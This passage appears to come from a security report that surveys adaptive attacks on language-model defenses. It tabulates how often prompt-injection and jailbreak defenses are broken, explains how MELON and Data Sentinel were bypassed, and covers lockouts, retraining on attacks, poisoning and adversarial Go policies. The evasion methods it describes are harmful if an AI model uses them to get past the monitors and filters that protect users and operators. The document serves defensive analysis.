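### Letting the attacker respond

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who knew about the defense and had plenty of computing power. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed collections of attacks or general methods not adapted to the defense.

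Their attacks worked in a loop. The attacker proposed some texts, measured how well each worked, kept the most promising and used them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradients: a program used the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning: a second language model wrote attacks and learned from their scores.
- Search: a language model rewrote the best attacks, and a program selected among the new versions.
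- People: more than 500 participants in an online contest tried to beat the defenses.

The researchers chose a suitable attack for each defense. The tests used different tasks and definitions of success, so the figures below aren't a ranking of the defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt with special delimiters | Over 95% |
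| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimized against jailbreaks | 96 to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents against injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Look for attacks with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
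| PIGuard | Looks for attacks with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a hidden request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The results for Protect AI show that a fixed test can be misleading. In Dorzhiev and Liu's comparison, a Protect AI detector missed only one of 15 injections. Protect AI's detector failed more than 90% of the time against an attacker who could see its scores and rewrite the text.

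Spotlighting is the defense in the table most like PPA. Fixed attacks had succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without prompt-based defenses such as Spotlighting. One common method was to present the malicious task as a necessary step in the user's task. This doesn't require a fake marker, so hiding the marker wouldn't stop it.

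They did not test PPA, and neither PPA paper shows how it would do against such a search. The Spotlighting result gives little reason for optimism. A useful test would generate new markers for every attempt and reward attacks that work with most of them.

#### Defenses with a hidden test

Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and the suspicious text, with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat the key. If the key is missing from the answer, Data Sentinel flags the text as having hijacked the detector.

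Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find text that passed this check but still changed what the main model did. In one test, the operator wanted to know whether a message was positive or negative, while the attacker wanted to know whether it was spam. The successful attack redefined the task so that the model answered the attacker's question. The attacker didn't need to learn the key, because the detector could repeat it correctly while the main model did the wrong task.

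MELON runs an agent twice. In the first run, MELON gives the agent the real request and records which tools the agent uses. In the second run, MELON replaces the request with a hidden instruction to summarize the text that the tools returned. If the agent uses any of the same tools again, MELON flags that text as containing an injected command.

This reverses the logic of parallel program variants, where a difference sets off the alarm. With MELON, the attacker only has to make the two runs differ to avoid detection. The search found texts that did this 76% of the time without any information about MELON. With information about how MELON worked, the attack program made the injected command conditional on not being asked for a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

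MELON's secrecy therefore accounted for at most 19 percentage points, and the attacker could gain those by reading the paper. Varying the wording of the hidden request wouldn't help much, because the condition applies to any request for a summary. The defender would need second tasks that an attacker can't distinguish from a real request.

#### What the success rates mean

These figures show that a determined attacker can find successful attacks, but not how often ordinary attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and they gave the attack on the detectors access to confidence scores, which a live service can withhold. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

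The human contest showed that people could succeed where the automated attacks failed. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

### Does random output help?

Language models usually have some randomness of their own. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should normally get the same answer.

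This randomness makes a single attack less certain to succeed, but it doesn't hide anything the attacker needs. An attacker can also resend a refused prompt and may succeed the next time, as with a randomized spam filter.

The disguised attack on PPA shows how quickly an attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts. Dorzhiev and Liu sent the same text each time, so any difference between runs came from the new markers, the model's sampling or both. With a 38% success rate, an attacker who can send the text five times has a 91% chance of getting through at least once, slightly higher than the 88% chance of a single attempt against the fixed list.

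An average success rate doesn't always translate this way. A 2% average could mean that every attack works on one try in 50, or that one attack in 50 always works and the others never do. Resending an attack 100 times gives an 87% chance of success in the first case, but in the second, resending a failed attack doesn't help and the attacker has to try different ones. Wang and colleagues ran each attack five times, which could help distinguish the two cases, but their results table gives only averages.

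An attacker can also get many tries by emailing the same hidden instruction to 1,000 similar agents. If it works 38% of the time, about 380 of them will follow it.

#### Turning the randomness off

Setting the temperature to zero removes these extra tries only if the prompt stays the same. PPA's new markers or a few edits by the attacker would change the prompt.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much success varies between attempts. They used each of 13 jailbreak methods to write ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions, then calculated the standard deviation of the results. For one method, ReNeLLM, the standard deviation was above zero on every question, so each set of ten prompts included both successes and failures. An attacker who tried all ten would therefore have succeeded on all 12 questions. The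 prompts in each set differed, so the variation can't be attributed to the model's sampling alone.

Random edits defeated the early suffixes, but they can also help attackers. An attacker using a method called BON randomly edits a request and tries again, so each attempt has a new chance of success even if the model's output is deterministic. In tests by Xu and colleagues, BON succeeded on 42.5% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 but only 3.5% of those to o1-mini, a later model that reasons before answering.

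Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer models did better because developers had trained them to reason about safety rules and tested them extensively against attacks. Neither explanation depends on hiding a random choice. But ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request as another task, succeeded against o1-mini 68.5% of the time.

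## Deciding how much adaptation to add

Developers can train a model to resist attacks before its release and change it afterward in response to actual attacks. These later changes don't require an agent with goals of its own.

### From a random draw to a planning agent

The options below run from the least to the most responsive:

1. One random draw: the system picks a secret value when it starts and keeps it.
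2. Scheduled redraws: it picks a new value at set times, whether or not anyone is attacking.
3. Fixed rules triggered by detection: it counts failures, for example, and locks the attacker out at a limit.
4. Updates learned from attacks: developers or software collect attacks and retrain the system to resist them.
5. An agent that plans against its opponent: it predicts how the attacker would respond to each of its possible actions and picks the action with the best expected result.

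Only the planning agent has to pursue a goal while it defends. A lockout just compares a count with a limit. Retraining a filter minimizes its errors on a set of examples, but the finished filter only sorts inputs and doesn't predict what anyone will do next. Critics of Drexler's bounded services therefore have to show that lockouts and updates, as well as randomness, fail against an adaptive opponent.

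More responsive defenses also give the attacker more to influence. Nobody can steer a fair random draw, because it doesn't depend on any evidence about the attacker. But an attacker can set off a lockout on purpose, feed false examples to a filter that learns, or mislead a planner about what is coming.

### A lockout after ten failures

Suppose a service hides an address with 16 random bits and shuts down after ten wrong guesses. The attacker's chance of success is

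10/65,536 ≈ 0.015%,

or about one in 6,550. Redrawing the address after every guess, by comparison, is worth at most one extra bit. To hold an attacker with 65,536 guesses to a 0.015% chance without a lockout, the defender would need N bits, where

65,536/2^N = 10/65,536.

This gives N ≈ 28.7, so the lockout is worth almost 13 extra bits.

The disadvantage, as Shacham and colleagues pointed out about crash monitors, is that anyone can now close the service with ten bad requests. Suppose the service reopens after each lockout. If the guesses themselves take almost no time and each lockout lasts for a time L, finding the address takes on average

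(32,768/10) × L ≈ 3,277 × L.

| Length of each lockout | Average time to find the address |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.3 days |
| 10 minutes | 23 days |
| 1 hour | 137 days |
| 1 day | 9 years |

The service is closed for nearly all of that time. A long lockout protects the secret well, but an attacker who only wants to cause an outage needs just ten requests per lockout.

The defender could lock out individual senders instead, which keeps the service open for everyone else. But an attacker with 1,000 addresses to send from would then get 10,000 guesses and a 15% chance of success.

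### Lockouts for language models

A failed attack doesn't crash a language model the way a wrong address guess crashes a server, so a lockout has to rely on a filter that sometimes flags innocent requests.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this with an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In a randomized version of the game in late 2024, about 15,400 players sent nearly 280,000 prompts. The defenses included a search for forbidden words, a second model that checked for malicious requests, and strict instructions to the first model. Some players beat all three combined.

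The researchers then calculated how many attacks the game would have stopped if it had ended a player's session after a certain number of flagged prompts. They counted only attacks that every filter had missed. With the combined defense and a limit of three flags, the lockout would have stopped 75% of them. The lockout works because players rarely succeed on the first try, and their earlier, clumsier attempts set off the filter.

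Pfister and colleagues call this an adaptive defense, although it is only a counter. Their 75% estimate comes from sessions without a lockout. A player who knew about the lockout might practice on another account or start a new session after two flags, so the estimate is probably too high for an adaptive attacker.

The lockout also affects ordinary users. Suppose the filter wrongly flags each innocent prompt with probability r, independently of the others. In a session of n prompts, the chance of at least three false flags is

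1 − (1 − r)ⁿ − nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ − C(n,2)r²(1 − r)ⁿ⁻².

For a session of 50 prompts, this is 1.4% if r is 1% and 46% if r is 5%. A limit of three is therefore reasonable with an accurate filter and unusable with a slightly worse one. Pfister and colleagues recommend choosing the limit by maximizing

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

where Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the share of users who finish without being blocked, and λ says how much the developer cares about users. They had to build longer user sessions artificially from single prompts, so a developer should measure R on the application's own traffic.

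### Learning from each attack

A lockout limits an attacker's tries but leaves the model just as vulnerable to the next person with the same jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a way to learn from attacks quickly. They assumed that developers would not prevent every new jailbreak but could detect some soon after they succeeded. The best version of the defense works as follows:

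1. Developers find one or more successful examples of a new type of jailbreak.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on them, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. Developers retrain a filter on the examples, the variations and a collection of harmless prompts. The filter checks each prompt before the main model sees it.

The researchers tried this with six types of jailbreak and three main models. After they gave the filter one example of each type, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. New variants of the jailbreaks, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. Without the generated variations, the average success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

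These results are impressive for one example per type. But the researchers prepared the variants in advance, and no attacker studied the updated filter and responded to it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it.

Updates also come too late to prevent the first harmful answers. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 100 times an hour, and detection and retraining together take eight hours. The model will give 800 harmful answers before the update, and at the measured rate an unseen variant would still succeed about six times an hour afterward. This may be tolerable if the answers are insults, but if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, the developer needs a defense that stops the attack the first time it is tried.

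Developers can also do some of this learning before release. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. This reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, from 45% to 7%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for meaningless suffixes, fell from 62% to 25%. The defense was aimed mainly at readable attacks, which may explain why it worked less well against GCG. Both attacks are established methods, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke other defenses trained on past attacks by designing an attack for each one.

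### What an attacker can teach the defense

A system that learns from attacks learns partly from what attackers choose to send. An attacker could send a flood of malicious requests that all mention a certain company, so that the retrained filter starts blocking the company's real customers. This is called poisoning. An attacker could also change tactics so gradually that the defender never notices anything to retrain on.

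Rapid response might make poisoning easier, because it turns one accepted example into as many as 1,000. Peng and colleagues did not test this, but they set the retrained filter's threshold so that it refused no more of a standard set of harmless prompts than before. This check would expose a general increase in blocking. It could miss a poisoned update that affected only one company's customers, because the standard set might not include prompts like theirs.

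In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that preventing attacks can make it harder to recover from them. A strict filter accepts only inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones. This makes it hard to fool, but an attacker who succeeds has learned to imitate legitimate inputs very well. The defender then has trouble finding the attacks and can't easily retrain the filter to reject them without also rejecting legitimate users. Sethi and colleagues similarly object to choosing among classifiers at random, because attackers can still learn too much by probing.

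Their remedy is to hide how important some features of the input are. A filter that relies on fewer features is easier to evade, but it reveals less about what legitimate inputs look like, so successful attacks stand out more. This makes sense if the defender can retrain quickly and a few successful attacks do little harm. The remedy again depends on a secret, because the attacker must not find out about the hidden features.

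A defender can reduce the risk of poisoning without keeping anything secret. Before each update goes live, the defender should test it on old attacks and on trusted examples from every important group of users. They should also keep the previous version in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

### A strong Go program and a weak opponent

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

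Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Most amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

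More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

#### Was randomizing tried?

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the researchers who later tried to fix KataGo tested randomization as a defense, but KataGo already plays somewhat randomly. It can choose its move at random from the ones it has searched most, and it judges the current position using randomly chosen rotations and reflections of the board. The adversary still won, presumably because the network misjudges rings whatever the random choices. Nobody designed this randomness to stop attacks, so the result is little evidence about how well randomization designed for that purpose would work.

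*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a more direct test on other AI agents, in which a noise-based defense called CAMP had no effect on opponents trained in a similar way. But CAMP was meant for a different threat, attackers who tamper with an agent's environment.

Picking a program at random for each game looks more promising. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. If a player had secretly picked one of the three programs at random for each game, the adversary would have won about 36% of games instead of 97%. This figure is rough because the programs' settings differed.

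But the programs shared a weakness. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Choosing a program at random would therefore have stopped the adversary most of the time but not the expert.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) points to the same problem with testing. It describes running 432 configurations of one attack method against six defended agents. The configurations that worked best against one agent often failed against the others, so a defense can look strong only because nobody tuned the attack to it.

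#### What retraining achieved

Wang and colleagues first found a different trick, which made KataGo end the game too early when it played without search. They added a rule against this, and the adversary that used the trick lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found the ring attack. The rule also created a new weakness by stopping KataGo from passing in some positions where passing is the right move.

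KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary more training, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two more defenses. For one, they retrained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table gives the results for ring attacks.

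| Program | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47% to 75% shows that a year and a half of retraining had not removed the weakness. Retraining didn't necessarily make KataGo worse, since the adversaries had different amounts of training. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, so changing the network stopped the old attack until the adversary had more training.

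The nine rounds did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the final program, using less than 5% as much computation as the defense. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, hardening weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

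### Would a planning agent do better?

The Go results support Drexler's critics in one respect. KataGo was a fixed system, and an opponent with time to study it won repeatedly with the same strategy. But KataGo already plans by searching for moves that lead to a win, and it predicts its opponent's moves by assuming that the opponent chooses moves the same way. It could not learn from its last game, whereas a human who had lost one ring of stones would watch out for the same attack in the next. Pursuing a goal was therefore not enough, and remembering past attacks might have helped more.

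A planning agent could still do things that simpler defenses can't. A lockout responds the same way to an attacker who is trying to guess a secret and one who wants the service to close. An agent that told them apart could shut the service to stop the guessing, but keep it running if the attacker wanted it closed. It could also look for weaknesses in the system before an attacker found them, or set a trap to find out what the attacker knew.

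Speed is another reason to use an agent. The extra training that brought the adversary back to 47% took about 1,155 days on one graphics processor, or less than 12 days on 100 processors. KataGo had been training on ring positions for five months. If attackers can adapt in days and developers need months, the system is vulnerable most of the time.

But updates don't have to be that slow. Rapid response can automate most of the work without giving any program a goal to pursue against the attacker, and people can check the result before it goes live. Narrow tasks are also easier to defend, which favors bounded services. In the password game, players facing GPT-4o-mini solved an average of 1.50 levels when it was a general chatbot and 1.01 when it only summarized text. The evidence is mixed, though. Among players who reached the level with all the defenses, more beat it in the summarizing version,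 perhaps because only the best players got that far.

A planner can also be wrong about its opponent. KataGo estimated a high chance of winning just before it lost, and a security agent that misjudged an attack as badly would have no reason to ask for help. To be useful, an agent must also have the power to close or change the service, so anyone who deceives it gains some of that power.

None of these experiments compared a planning defender with rules and updates that cost the same. The case for an agent is strongest where attacks move too fast for people to respond, a single successful attack is very damaging, and no fixed rule can limit the damage. Rules can limit the damage in most of the systems discussed so far, so a defender should try them first.

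### A procedure for choosing

1. List the attacks and check the three conditions for each. Is the random choice secret, do different choices defeat different attacks, and does the attacker get few tries? If all three hold, draw once and stop there.
2. If the choice leaks, fix the leak. If that isn't possible yet, redraw faster than an attacker can use what leaked.
3. If the attacker gets too many tries, add a limit. Decide whether it applies to each sender or to the whole service, and estimate what it would cost if someone set it off on purpose.
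4. If one attack works against every choice, don't add more randomness. Remove the flaw, or restrict what the system can do when the attack succeeds.
5. If nobody can remove the flaw, as with many weaknesses in trained models, learn from attacks. This is suitable if the defender can detect successes, each success does limited harm, and updates arrive faster than attackers adapt. Check every update for poisoning.
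6. Consider a planning agent only for what remains. Give it as few powers as possible, let people overrule it, and test it against opponents trained specifically to beat it.

The table applies the procedure to some of the earlier cases.

| System and attack | Condition that fails | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 29 random bits, blind guessing | None, if someone notices the crashes | Nothing beyond one draw |
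| Server with 16 random bits, blind guessing | Few tries | A lockout, if outages are tolerable |
| Server that leaks an address | Secrecy | A repair, and fast redraws until it is ready |
| Linux with Copy Fail | Different choices defeat different attacks | The patch |
| Email agent, prompt injection | Different choices defeat different attacks; few tries | Limits on the agent's tools, then a filter that learns |
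| KataGo, ring attack | Different choices defeat different attacks; few tries | Retraining, with a new adversary to test each version |
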